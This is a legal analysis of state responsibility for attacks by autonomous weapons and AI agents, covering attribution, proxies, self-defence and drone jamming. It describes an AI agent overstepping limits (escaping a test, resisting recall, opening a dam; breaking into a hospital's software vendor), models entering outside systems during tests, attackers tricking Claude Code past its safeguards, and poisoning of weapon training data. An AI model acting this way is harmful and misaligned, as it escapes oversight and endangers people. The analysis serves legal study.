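Haataja treats autonomous cyber tools as means that people use to reach a goal they set in advance. He argues that autonomy modifies people's control over the software but does not end it, even when the software surprises its developers, as Mayhem did. The relevant officials include those who bought, designed and programmed the tool, as long as they worked for a state organ. The state that was hit can therefore point to their conduct as well as to the tool's activation.

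Haataja's hardest case is a hypothetical official in the state behind Stuxnet who alters the program so that it also disrupts a private Iranian company competing with the official's family business. This looks like private conduct, which Article 7 does not cover. Haataja nevertheless thinks the operation would probably appear official. The victim would see no uniform or barracks, but it might see servers and code that investigators already associate with a state agency. An adviser on the other side could fairly object that the appearance of state involvement is easy to fake.

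Haataja also thinks a government could not escape responsibility by making its software a legal person, like a company. International law can treat a body as a state organ in fact, whatever domestic law calls it, if the body depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. People would also still have to program and register the software. He sees no conceptual obstacle to treating such software as an "entity" under Articles 4 and 5, whereas Boutin takes the word to mean groups of humans. The disagreement has no practical effect yet, because an ordinary military program is not a legal person and the officials who run it are already state organs.

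Haataja's argument is weaker when he says that software cannot act contrary to its programming, so whatever it does serves the goal people gave it. A machine does obey its code, but that fact is less informative about a system that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote the rule that led it to a given target. Attribution does not need Haataja's claim, since under Article 4 it depends on who deployed the system and in what capacity.

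### Whether the human link can become too thin

Boutin, who raises the most developed doubt, argues that attribution relies on a causal link between the breach and something a person did or failed to do, and that AI can weaken this link. An operator who has two seconds to veto a machine's choice, or who approves recommendations too complex to check, may contribute almost nothing to the result.

She considers four situations. When an operator uses software as an aid and can also see the target, the operator's conduct is enough for attribution. When an air-defence system fires automatically after someone activates it, she relies on the commanders and politicians who decided to deploy it and set its limits, rather than on the operator. When software recommends targets and a person formally approves them, she relies on either the operator or the people who adopted the system, depending on how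 much real control the operator had. She thinks the link may become too weak only in the fourth situation, a future system that people regard as independent, perhaps even sentient, and that evolves beyond human control. For that system she suggests Article 8, with the machine itself acting on the state's instructions or under its control. She dislikes this idea because it implies that machines can have legal or moral standing of their own.

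Gaeta replies that if choosing to deploy an air-defence system is a close enough cause of what it later hits, she sees no reason why choosing to deploy a more capable one is not. A causation test that loose would exclude nothing, because any deployment by a state organ would satisfy it. She also argues that Boutin's use of Article 8 would fail when it was most needed, because Article 7, the rule about exceeding instructions, does not extend to those whose conduct is the state's only through Article 8. This second point is right but slightly overstated, since under the Commission's commentary a state is still responsible for unauthorised acts that were incidental to the mission.

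The drafting history favours Gaeta on causation. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's early work on the subject, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", and the Commission accepted that it is a legal rule about whose conduct counts. Ago also wrote that only the actions or omissions of individuals or groups can be attributed to a state, which supports Boutin on the need for a human being. The two positions are compatible as long as somebody deployed the system.

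Gaeta and Boutin also differ little in practice. Gaeta, discussing Boutin, takes the last situation to cover any weapon that an operator can no longer interfere with. Boutin describes a much stranger case, and she puts systems that run fully autonomously after activation in the category where deployment is enough. The patrol drone belongs in that category. Both writers would hold the border force's state responsible for it, and Boutin explicitly says there is no responsibility gap for states.

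Causation becomes relevant at the next stage, when deciding whether the state breached a rule. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that Article 2(4) presupposes a connection between a state's conduct and the harm, although the text does not mention one. On that approach, an adviser asks first whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and then whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. For the border post, the first question is easy to answer. The deploying state would contest foreseeability, which would matter far more for a program that had spread through several foreign networks before it did any damage. This approach is compatible with Gaeta's view, because she allows that a particular rule may require causation as part of the breach.

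Pacholska notes that international law has no general rule making a state responsible for its inanimate objects, only special regimes such as the one for space objects. Proof that a state owns the drone is therefore not enough to attribute the attack to it. The state's link to the attack would be quite different if thieves had stolen and launched the drone, or if a third state had hijacked it. The struck state needs to show that an organ of the deploying state put the system to use, and activation records, patrol schedules or the deploying state's own admission will usually show this. A state that apologises for "a malfunction of our patrol drone" concedes most of what Article 4 requires, though it may add that it admits no breach.

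### The responsibility gap

Much of the unease about attribution comes from a different problem, the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that learning machines will make harmful mistakes that neither their makers nor their users could have predicted, so it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Lawyers have applied the idea mostly to war crimes, where the question is whether a court can convict a person.

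A conviction normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind. Gaeta thinks the act is no obstacle, because the user of an autonomous weapon directs the attack. The guilty mind is harder to establish. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court who charges someone with attacking civilians must show intent as to both the attack and the civilian status of those attacked, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have accepted recklessness about their status. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise argues that programmers and commanders are not criminally responsible merely for contributing to the chain of events, but must also have acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Programmers are even harder to convict, since they usually do their work in peacetime with no connection to a particular war.

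Malik and colleagues show why it is difficult to close the gap by charging superiors who "should have known" what their system might do, as some writers hope to. In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and required information that put the commander on notice of offences. Knowing that a weapon carries some risk was not enough. The International Criminal Court's statute uses "should have known" for military commanders, so the argument remains open there, but a machine may act so fast that nobody is warned beforehand. Gaeta notes that the gap is not total, because someone who attacks again with a system that has already hit the wrong targets may well have the necessary intent.

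Governments have accepted in the Geneva talks that none of this is a defence for the state. A 2022 report by the expert group there, quoted by Pacholska, affirms that a state is internationally responsible for its wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), states have also affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. These statements are not legally binding, but they would embarrass a government that later blamed an attack on the weapon itself.

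Abhimanyu George Jain, writing in the same volume as Haataja, sensibly argues that when no individual is guilty of a wartime violation, it is better to enforce the law against the warring party than to stretch the criminal law. Individual guilt and state responsibility can be separated in the border post case too. A military court may acquit the officer who activated the drone because nobody could have expected it to mistake a floodlight for a gun. The neighbouring state can still bring its claim for the two guards, and the acquittal is not a defence to that claim.

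## Attributing a system run by a company or armed group, or by no state

The shooting of the two guards was attributable to the state because an officer of its border force had activated the drone. But many autonomous systems are operated by people outside government. Militias buy loitering munitions, security firms fly patrol drones, and anyone with an account can run a software agent. International law does not normally attribute private conduct to a state, even when the people involved are its citizens, act from its territory or work for a company it owns.

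Suppose an armed group based in one country launches eight loitering munitions over the border. Each picks its own target on arrival, and together they burn a fuel depot and kill eleven workers. Another state had supplied the munitions and trained the group's crews. Under three of the Articles on State Responsibility, the attack could be attributed to the *host state*, from whose territory the group launched the munitions, or to the *supplier*. If none of the three applies, the question is whether the struck state may use force against the group even though its attack is not attributable to any state.

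### Powers the state has delegated

Article 5 applies to a person or entity that is not a state organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", provided it was acting in that capacity at the time. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the company's use of those powers, but not for its ticket sales.

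Attribution through delegated public authority helps a struck state because it does not have to prove that the government controlled the operation. Even if the company had complete discretion over how to do the job, it makes little difference whether it used a human guard or a drone that selected whom to stop without human input. Delegation is harder to establish, because the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. A statute that lets any business defend its own premises or network is not enough. What counts as governmental also varies with a country's history, so the adviser looks at how the company got its powers, what they are for and whom it answers to.

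Haataja's chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's book uses an example from the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. In it, a state that cannot protect its own networks authorises a company to do so by passive means, and the company hacks back at an intruder without permission. The state is responsible, because the company exceeded its authority while doing the state's job. If the company's tool also encrypts strangers' files for ransom, that act is not attributable to the state, because the company is acting for itself. By the same reasoning, if the company set a software agent to guard a ministry's network and the agent disabled a foreign server it took for the source of an attack, the state would be responsible.

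Nobody had given the group that burned the fuel depot any public powers, so Article 5 does not help there.

### Instructions, direction or control

Under Article 8, private conduct counts as a state's if the state instructed the person or group to carry it out, or directed or controlled them while they did so. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct complained of. A close relationship between the state and the group is not enough by itself.

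Most of the argument has been about control. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. It held that even general control over a force so dependent on its sponsor was not enough to make the sponsor responsible for what the force did. The United States must have had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the contras committed the alleged violations. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, and for some operations in which it had taken a direct part, but not for everything the contras did.

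In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted a looser test, *overall control*, in the Tadić case. Under this test, a state must help plan and supervise an organised armed group's military operations, as well as pay and equip the group, but it need not direct each operation. The tribunal was trying an individual and needed to know whether the war in Bosnia was international. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it stretched that responsibility too far. The Court applied effective control to the Srebrenica massacre and found that Serbia had neither instructed nor controlled the killers.

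The outcome of the fuel-depot case could depend on which test applies. Supplying weapons and training does not meet either test. If the supplier's officers had also sat in on the group's planning for the season, that would probably establish overall control, but not effective control unless they had directed this raid. An adviser who relies on overall control should know that the Court has rejected that test. A more common mistake is to treat funding as proof of control, which it is not under either test.

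In the Bosnia judgment, the Court required the state to have given instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, rather than for the group's activities in general, but it did not explain how specific those instructions must be. James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the Articles, thought that a state which gives open-ended instructions may be responsible for acts incidental to the task, or "conceivably within its expressed ambit".

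When a group disobeys a state, attribution also depends on whether the act was incidental to the operation. According to Haataja, the Tallinn Manual's experts would attribute the damage to a state if it hired a company to sabotage one country's industrial systems and the malware spread to another's, but not if the company kept the malware and used it on a different country for its own reasons. A state that gives lawful instructions is not generally responsible if private people carry them out unlawfully. But a state with effective control of an operation remains responsible even if the group ignores a particular order.

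### When people set only the goal

Autonomy adds another step between the state and the attack. The contras decided what to do when they reached a village, and the Court could ask who had told them to do it. A hacker using a software agent may type in an objective and decide almost nothing after launch, while the agent chooses which networks to enter and in what order.

Haataja argues that people control a group's software in advance, as they do a state's own software. The state instructs the group, the group programs the tool to follow those instructions, and the link to the state remains even if the tool then runs for weeks in a closed network that nobody can reach. This seems right, but his further claim that software cannot act against its programming does not settle which of an agent's acts were incidental to the mission.

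Users give today's agents a goal and some limits in ordinary language, and an agent may break those limits even when its code runs as written. The adviser therefore has to compare the agent's act with what the state asked for.

Suppose an intelligence service hires hackers to copy shipping records from a foreign port authority. The hackers give the goal to an AI agent and leave it to run unsupervised. The agent cannot get into the port's system, so it breaks into the software firm that serves the port, which knocks out a hospital that uses the same firm. The break-in served the task, and the outage resembles the damage from malware that spreads too far, so both are probably incidental. Marques argues that states should answer for the predictable effects of AI cyber tools they deploy without adequate testing or supervision, which would support the same result if the service knew how the hackers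 worked. Using the hospital's computers to mine cryptocurrency would be much harder to connect with the service's instructions.

Attribution is difficult when the state sets only a vague goal. Suppose the service had said only "damage their economy". On Crawford's approach, that instruction would cover many acts. On a strict reading of the Bosnia judgment, it is not an instruction for any particular operation, so the acts would not be attributed to the state. A government could exploit the strict reading by giving its proxies broad aims and letting the machine select the operations. Crawford's approach is better, though the Court has not adopted it.

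Supplying autonomous weapons may also give a state more influence over an attack than supplying rifles would. The Tallinn Manual treats effective control as including the ability to start the parts of an operation and to order them to stop. If the supplier of the loitering munitions had loaded the target profile for fuel tanks and kept a code that could disable the munitions in flight, it would have made many of the decisions a crew normally makes. But the Nicaragua judgment requires control that the state actually exercised, so a disabling code that was never used is weak evidence of control. The adviser should find out who wrote the target profile, who chose the area and date, and whether the supplier had ever stopped a launch.

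### Adoption after the event

Under Article 11, an attack is attributed to a state that had no part in it if the state later clearly acknowledges the attack and adopts it as its own. The leading example is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. The Court treated the occupation as Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had announced that it would continue and other Iranian authorities had carried out that policy.

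A state does not adopt a group's conduct by praising it or staying silent about it. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) applies Article 11 to Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and concludes that reports of Iran's president congratulating the Hamas leader are not enough to show that Iran adopted the attack. A state can, however, adopt conduct through its actions. The Tallinn Manual's experts would count it as adoption if a government used its own cyber forces to shield a group from counter-operations so that the group could continue on its behalf.

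The rule can also apply to a well-meaning government, because a state may accept responsibility for conduct that it opposed and regrets, provided its intention is clear. The host state in the fuel-depot case should therefore say that it regrets the attack and will help the victims, without saying that it accepts responsibility for it. If the group ever takes power, this wording will matter less, because Article 10 makes the conduct of a successful insurgent movement the conduct of the state it comes to govern.

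### Two real cases

On 13 November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) quotes the company's account. The attackers tricked the tool into bypassing its safeguards. Claude Code then found weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, all with "minimal human supervision". Anthropic linked the campaign to a "Chinese state-sponsored group".

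"State-sponsored" is not a legal category, so attribution depends on how the attackers were connected to China. If they were a unit of an intelligence service, their conduct would be attributable to China under Article 4. If they were a company that Chinese law had empowered to spy, Article 5 would probably apply, since the Tallinn Manual gives espionage as an example. If they were hired hackers, attribution would require that China instructed them or controlled the operation. If sponsorship meant only money and equipment, the Nicaragua judgment weighs against attribution.

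The tool's independence does little to weaken the case against whoever was behind the theft, because people chose the targets beforehand and intended the theft. The attackers' relationship with the Chinese state is uncertain. A company can learn a good deal from how customers use its product, but evidence of a ministry's orders to a contractor would normally be found elsewhere, and a victim's government would need its own intelligence to find it. Even with that evidence, the government could not claim self-defence on the usual view, because stealing data falls far short of an armed attack.

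The other case involved no known state sponsor. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. These intrusions were not the conduct of any state, because a company testing its own product is not exercising governmental authority, and no government is known to have ordered the intrusions or adopted them afterwards. The victims can still seek redress from the companies under domestic law.

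The result would be different if a government institute had run the test, because its conduct would be the state's under Article 4. If a ministry had hired a company to test a model against a simulated network, and the model had escaped, the state would probably not be responsible for the intrusion under Article 8, because the ministry's instructions would have been lawful. The state might still be responsible for its own carelessness if it had specified an unsafe test.

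### Self-defence when no state is behind the attack

The evidence might clear both governments of the attack on the fuel depot by showing that the supplier did not control the raid and the host state did not know of it. The group would still have forty munitions in a valley 30 kilometres inside the host state, which refuses to let foreign forces in. Whether the struck state may bomb the valley is among the most disputed questions in the law on the use of force.

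The International Court of Justice has leaned towards limiting self-defence to attacks attributable to a state. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it described Article 51 as concerning an armed attack by one state against another. Several judges disagreed, including Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal. A year later, in the Congo's case against Uganda, the Court found that the rebel attacks Uganda complained of were not attributable to the Congo, but it left open whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could justify self-defence.

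Article 3(g) of the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression may offer a middle course. It covers a state that sends armed bands to carry out grave attacks, and a state's "substantial involvement" in such attacks. Tsagourias argues that the drafters meant "substantial involvement" to cover serious complicity, and that the International Court of Justice stripped the phrase of meaning in the Nicaragua judgment by holding that supplying weapons and logistical support does not amount to an armed attack. Judge Jennings objected at the time that, if other forms of support were excluded too, little short of a direct attack by a state's own forces would count as an armed attack. His objection is stronger against a state that supplies autonomous weapons, because a weapon that finds its own target replaces some of the skill a sponsor once had to teach. As the law stands, a state that arms a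 group may be using force unlawfully without giving the attacked state a right to bomb the supplier.

Tsagourias argues that the attacked state may act against the group, because an armed attack is a factual occurrence, whoever commits it. Article 51 specifies the victim, a member of the United Nations, but not the attacker. The right of self-defence is older than the Charter and once covered dangers from private bands as well as states. He also treats it as a rule separate from the ban on force in Article 2(4), so the right can extend beyond states even though the ban applies only between them. In his view, self-defence is not a punishment for a wrongful act. If it were, no state could act against an imminent attack, because no wrongful act would have occurred yet.

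The textual point is strong, and state practice gives it some support. The United States, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Germany, Belgium and Norway all sent the Security Council letters defending the use of force against the Islamic State group in Syria. In 2019 Germany's constitutional court said it was at least tenable to read the right of self-defence as covering attacks by non-state actors. India has said that the source of an attack is irrelevant to that right.

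The difficulty is that the host state has attacked nobody, yet its territory will be bombed. Tsagourias relies on Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which lawful self-defence excuses incidental breaches of other obligations, here the duty to respect the host's sovereignty. But the International Law Commission left open how Article 21 affects third states. Opponents also say that bombing a country's territory is force against that country, and that nothing can excuse it if the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart. Tsagourias replies that the ban's peremptory status is not settled. He adds that states whose territory others have struck usually complain about sovereignty rather than Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force, perhaps because the bombing state has no hostile intent towards them. The argument about intent is shaky,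 and his own footnote lists a book he co-wrote among the works that reject a requirement of hostile intent.

Governments that use force in these circumstances have mostly avoided the theory and relied on the *unable or unwilling* doctrine, under which a victim may act against the group if the host state cannot or will not stop it. The United States has used the doctrine most openly. Iran has made similar arguments about Kurdish groups in Iraq, but has also condemned American and British strikes on the Houthis as a violation of Yemen's sovereignty. Mexico told other governments in 2021 that the doctrine has no basis in Article 51, and Tsagourias cites Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam as further evidence that its status is unsettled. He also objects that nobody has defined "unable" or "unwilling", or said how much proof either needs. He is right that the doctrine is at most a test of whether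 force is necessary, so it cannot supply a right that Article 51 does not give.

Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, would drop "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine when groups use weapons built on AI. Few states can reliably stop such weapons, and the least developed are the worst placed to do so. The current doctrine would therefore expose poor countries to foreign bombing for a weakness they cannot fix. This is convincing for software, because an agent can run on rented servers in a dozen countries, and if failure to find it justified force, almost any of them could become a target. The argument is less persuasive for the valley, where the munitions are in one known place and may fly again tonight. Without "unable", the struck state could only shoot them down as they crossed the border.

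An adviser who accepts Tsagourias's position should tell the minister that many states would support it, others would call the strike illegal, and the Court has never endorsed it. The case is strongest if the attacks are continuing, the host state has been asked to act, and the strikes hit only the group.

### An agent that nobody instructed

If an armed attack doesn't have to be carried out by a state, the next question is whether it has to be carried out by a human. Suppose a company's AI agent escapes a test, keeps running despite attempts to recall it and opens the floodgates of a foreign dam, though nobody wanted this to happen.

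The phrase "regardless of its perpetrator", read literally, would cover the agent. The people downstream drown whether a militia or a program takes over the dam's controls, and a program that keeps trying new routes into those controls is in some respects more like a militia than a storm. But Tsagourias was writing about groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, and he also holds that defensive force must target the author of the attack, meaning a state or a non-state actor. A program does not fit easily into either category. The word "attack" also ordinarily implies an attacker, and people would not normally say that a runaway ship had attacked the harbour it hit.

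Making the software a legal person would not resolve this, since domestic law can grant that status to almost anything. No state appears to have claimed self-defence against an AI system acting on nobody's behalf, and such a claim would be weak at present. It is sounder to treat the agent as a dangerous object and look for the people who released it and can stop it. If a phone call to the company would shut it down, force would not be necessary even if the agent did count as an attacker. If the people who released it cannot stop it and it is running on a server abroad, the victim state would do better to ask the host to disconnect the machine. As a last resort, it might disable the server itself and rely on the separate plea of necessity, which excuses some breaches of international law committed to avert a grave and imminent peril.

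### What the host state owes

A host state that is not responsible for an attack may still be responsible for letting it happen. Under a duty that goes back to the Corfu Channel judgment, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Lawyers call this standard of conduct *due diligence*. Because the breach is the host state's own failure to act, the attacked state does not have to attribute the group's conduct to the host state.

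A host state's duty to prevent attacks from its territory is one of effort, so a host that did everything reasonable has broken no rule even if the attack succeeded. Its efforts are judged first by what it knew and then by what it had the capacity to do. The tests Terranova cites include whether the host makes such attacks a crime, investigates them, and prosecutes or extradites those responsible. This standard fits poorly with the unable or unwilling doctrine, which allows a poor state that tried hard and failed to be bombed even though it did nothing wrong.

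In the fuel-depot case, the host may truthfully say that it did not know about the valley. The adviser should end that defence by sending the host the coordinates and asking it to seize the munitions, arrest the crews and report back by a fixed date. If the host does nothing, its failure will be much easier to prove after the next launch.

The same reasoning applies, less certainly, to governments with AI companies on their territory. After the incidents of 2026, such a government would find it hard to claim it did not know that a test could reach a foreign network. Reasonable steps might include requiring companies to isolate their tests and to warn foreign victims promptly, but no treaty sets these out. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding law in cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule. Some experts at a workshop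 described by the Lieber Institute also warned that the scale of AI-enabled attacks may exceed what even a willing state can handle.

Failing in due diligence does not by itself make a host state a lawful target. It entitles the struck state to protest, demand that the host act and claim reparation, but the amount depends on what the struck state can prove the host could have prevented. A warning could have saved the crews of the British warships from the mines, and the Court ordered Albania to pay for the damage to the ships. In Bosnia's case, the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have stopped the killing. So the struck state will need evidence that a search of the valley would have found the munitions in time.

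## When another state has jammed, deceived or taken over the system

One state's military may tamper with another state's weapon, which then hits a country that neither was fighting. Both states have contributed to the strike, and the struck country's adviser has to decide whether to hold one, both or neither responsible.

The legal result depends on what the tampering did. *Jamming* blocks the signals that a system uses to navigate or communicate with its operator. The system may crash, drift off course or continue on its own, and the jammer does not choose which. *Deception* feeds the system false information, such as a wrong position, a disguised building or corrupted training data. The system then works normally but goes to the wrong place or picks the wrong target. In a *takeover*, the state that tampers (the *interfering state*) gives the orders itself.

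### Whose conduct the strike is

Takeover is the easiest case. If a foreign military seizes a drone in flight and steers it into a building, the strike is that military's conduct. This follows from Gaeta's view of weapons as tools, because the soldiers now using the tool belong to the interfering state. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, sees a strong argument that, under the law on conduct during war, a state that takes complete control of an incoming weapon and then uses it to cause harm has become the attacker. The deploying state is still responsible for its own conduct, such as leaving the drone badly protected or telling nobody that it had lost control.

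Jamming does not replace the mission that the deploying state gave the system. Boothby thinks it is difficult to call deflecting a weapon an attack if the deflecting state did not direct it at anything else. On that view, the state that fired the weapon remains the violent actor. But he leaves open whether the firing state, the deflecting state or both breach the Charter when a missile is deflected onto a third country.

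If one state's crew launches a drone and another state's signals unit jams it, both acts are attributable, because the crew and the unit are each organs of their state. What each state is responsible for then depends on the rule it may have broken and on causation. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, would hold each state to what a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen. On this view, the deploying state is responsible if it should have known that jamming could bring the drone down, for instance because a similar drone had already crashed that way, but not if the interference was unprecedented or highly sophisticated. The jamming state is not responsible if it could reasonably expect only to cut the drone's link to its operator, and the drone unexpectedly crashed. If neither state could reasonably have foreseen the crash, neither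 has used force in Buchan's view.

Buchan is stricter about deception. A state that tricks an armed drone into misidentifying its target is a legal cause of the strike, because any reasonable state would know that force will follow. The deploying state may also be a legal cause if it tested the drone poorly or sent it out again after an enemy had fooled it.

Some deception is close to takeover. False position signals can simply confuse a drone, but they can also bring it to a place the interfering state has picked. That state has then chosen what the drone will hit without holding the controls, and it is hard to see why the law should treat it more leniently than a state that hijacks the drone. An adviser should give more weight to who chose the place than to whether engineers call the interference deception or takeover.

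### The diverted drones of 2026

During 2026 Ukraine intensified its long-range drone attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports, especially Primorsk and Ust-Luga. Hallam (2026) notes in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* that the route runs close to Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, and that Russian drone defences can disturb navigation. Many of these drones probably fall outside the definition of an autonomous system, because their crews pick the target before launch, but the legal problem is the same.

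On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania. Two days later, others crashed in Latvia and into the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant, without disrupting the power supply (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński 2026, *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*). Finland found four on its territory in late March and early April.

The most serious incident took place on 7 May, when three drones crossed into Latvia from Russia. One hit an oil storage site in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed, and the third flew back out. Latvia's governing coalition collapsed that month amid arguments over how it had handled stray drones. The incursions have continued. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*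 that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during one night in November.

The affected governments described these events in quite different legal terms. Latvia's Ministry of Defence, in *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026), held Russia responsible before the military had confirmed where the drones came from. It cited Russia's attack on Ukraine and the ability of Russian electronic warfare to change a drone's course. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires the same day and protested that Russia's war was creating risks across the region. Latvia did not allege in either statement that Russia had attacked it.

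Finland blamed Ukraine after two drones entered Finnish territory on 3 May, during an attack on Primorsk. European Pravda's *Finnish defence minister condemns Ukrainian drones entering Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that the minister, Antti Häkkänen, attributed the straying to negligence and said that Ukraine must plan its operations to minimise the risk from Russian interference. The Finnish and Latvian positions are compatible, since Russia and Ukraine could both have broken a rule.

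Ukraine apologised to the Baltic states and Finland but said Russia had diverted the drones deliberately. Its foreign minister said on 10 May that investigations had confirmed this, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace* (2026). Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, also called the diversions deliberate on 22 May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). Earlier in the spring, an Estonian defence official quoted by RBC-Ukraine had said only that the drones had either strayed or been diverted.

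The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry instead accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack St Petersburg. Latvia has repeatedly denied giving permission, and in May it lodged a formal protest over the claim.

### What Russia's intent would change

The fullest legal analysis so far, Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, separates the rules that depend on intent from those that do not. A state that causes a military aircraft to enter another state's airspace without consent violates that state's sovereignty, even if it did not mean to. Russia therefore violated the Baltic states' sovereignty even if its operators only wanted to protect an oil port. The analysis treats attribution as straightforward because Russian military units were almost certainly doing the jamming.

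In their view the ban on force is different, because Article 2(4) forbids force "against" another state, and they take that word to imply a purpose. On this reading, Russia used force against Latvia if it steered a drone into the Rēzekne oil tanks, even though the drone was Ukrainian, but probably did not if the drone strayed there. They would make an exception for a state that knows its defences are likely to send armed drones into neighbouring countries but takes no precautions and gives no warning, because that much disregard could count as acting "against" the neighbours. Buchan rejects any requirement of intent.

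On the majority view, even a deliberate diversion would not have given Latvia a right of self-defence, because the damage was too slight to count as an armed attack. But the lawyers think it would have started an international armed conflict between Russia and Latvia, a NATO member, since even brief hostilities between two states are enough. A government should therefore want good evidence before alleging a deliberate diversion.

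There is little public evidence that Russia redirected the drones, and Kyiv has an interest in blaming a Russian plot, which reflects better on it than bad planning. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers it likely in *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* that claims of systematic redirection are exaggerated, and that navigation errors caused by electronic disruption explain most cases. The Just Security lawyers mention another possibility for Rēzekne, in which nobody chose the target. Jamming may have left a drone to rely on its onboard software, which mistook a Latvian oil terminal for a Russian one.

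Navigation error seems the most likely cause of most of the incursions, since few of the hundreds of drones that Ukraine has launched have strayed. But it is a weaker excuse for Russia now than it was in March, because by May Russian commanders had seen that their jamming could send drones into neighbouring countries.

### Whether Ukraine could plead force majeure

The rule on airspace also applies to Ukraine regardless of intent. Ukraine's right of self-defence against Russia does not permit it to fly over Latvia. Its most obvious legal defence is *force majeure*.

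Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses a breach if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible for the state to comply. The Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that drives a state aircraft into foreign territory, and a drone that has lost its bearings through jamming is similar. A state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct, alone or with other factors, caused the situation, or if it had assumed the risk.

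Ukraine had a respectable plea of force majeure in March, but it has since become weaker. Ukraine's spokesman said in June that Kyiv had in some cases warned its partners in advance, according to Stezhensky in *Kyiv apologizes as stray drones test allies' patience and air defense systems*. The warnings are evidence of good faith, but also evidence that Ukraine saw the danger coming. That does not rule out the plea, because an irresistible force does not have to be a surprise. But if Ukraine could have flown a safer route, an incursion was not impossible to avoid, which is more or less Häkkänen's complaint.

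Assumption of risk is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the commentary requires a state to accept the risk unequivocally and towards the state to which it owes the obligation. A state that launches a drone that might stray has not told Latvia that it will accept responsibility whatever happens.

Russia cannot use the excuse at all, because it switched on the equipment that created the situation.

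### The poisoned underwater vehicles

The stray drones did little damage. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has devised a scenario with much graver consequences. State A builds a fleet of armed underwater vehicles that stay at sea and fire missiles when they detect an actual or imminent attack. State B corrupts the vehicles' training data so that they will detect threats where none exist. B knows that they may fire at harmless objects but does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles mistake a 1,000-passenger cruise ship registered in State C for a warship about to attack, and launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory.

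This is deception, so the strike is still A's conduct. A's navy put the vehicles to sea, gave them the job they were doing, and could presumably have switched them off. B could not choose when they fired or what they fired at. Deeks describes B as having in effect hijacked the system, but that seems right only if B can direct the vehicles.

She distinguishes two cases by when B interfered. If B corrupted the data before A had finished testing, A is probably responsible, provided a reasonable state would have protected its data better and found the problem in testing. If A tested carefully and had reasonable security, and B broke in afterwards, A has a much better case that it met the standard of care, or that force majeure excuses it.

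Force majeure does not fit A's situation neatly, even in the later version. The launch was involuntary in the sense that nobody in A's government wanted it. But A had made it possible by letting a machine fire without human approval, and Deeks expects some lawyers to say that a state which does this should foresee hacking. On the commentary's narrow reading, that is not enough to show that A assumed the risk. It better supports the argument that the event was not unforeseen, or that A's own conduct contributed to it. Under the commentary, though, a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith can still rely on force majeure.

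The plea has a more basic weakness, because Article 26 of the same text rules out every excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, and many lawyers consider the ban on force to be one. If they are right, force majeure might excuse Ukraine's intrusion into Latvian airspace but could not excuse missiles that breached Article 2(4). A would do better to argue that its honest and reasonable mistake was not a breach.

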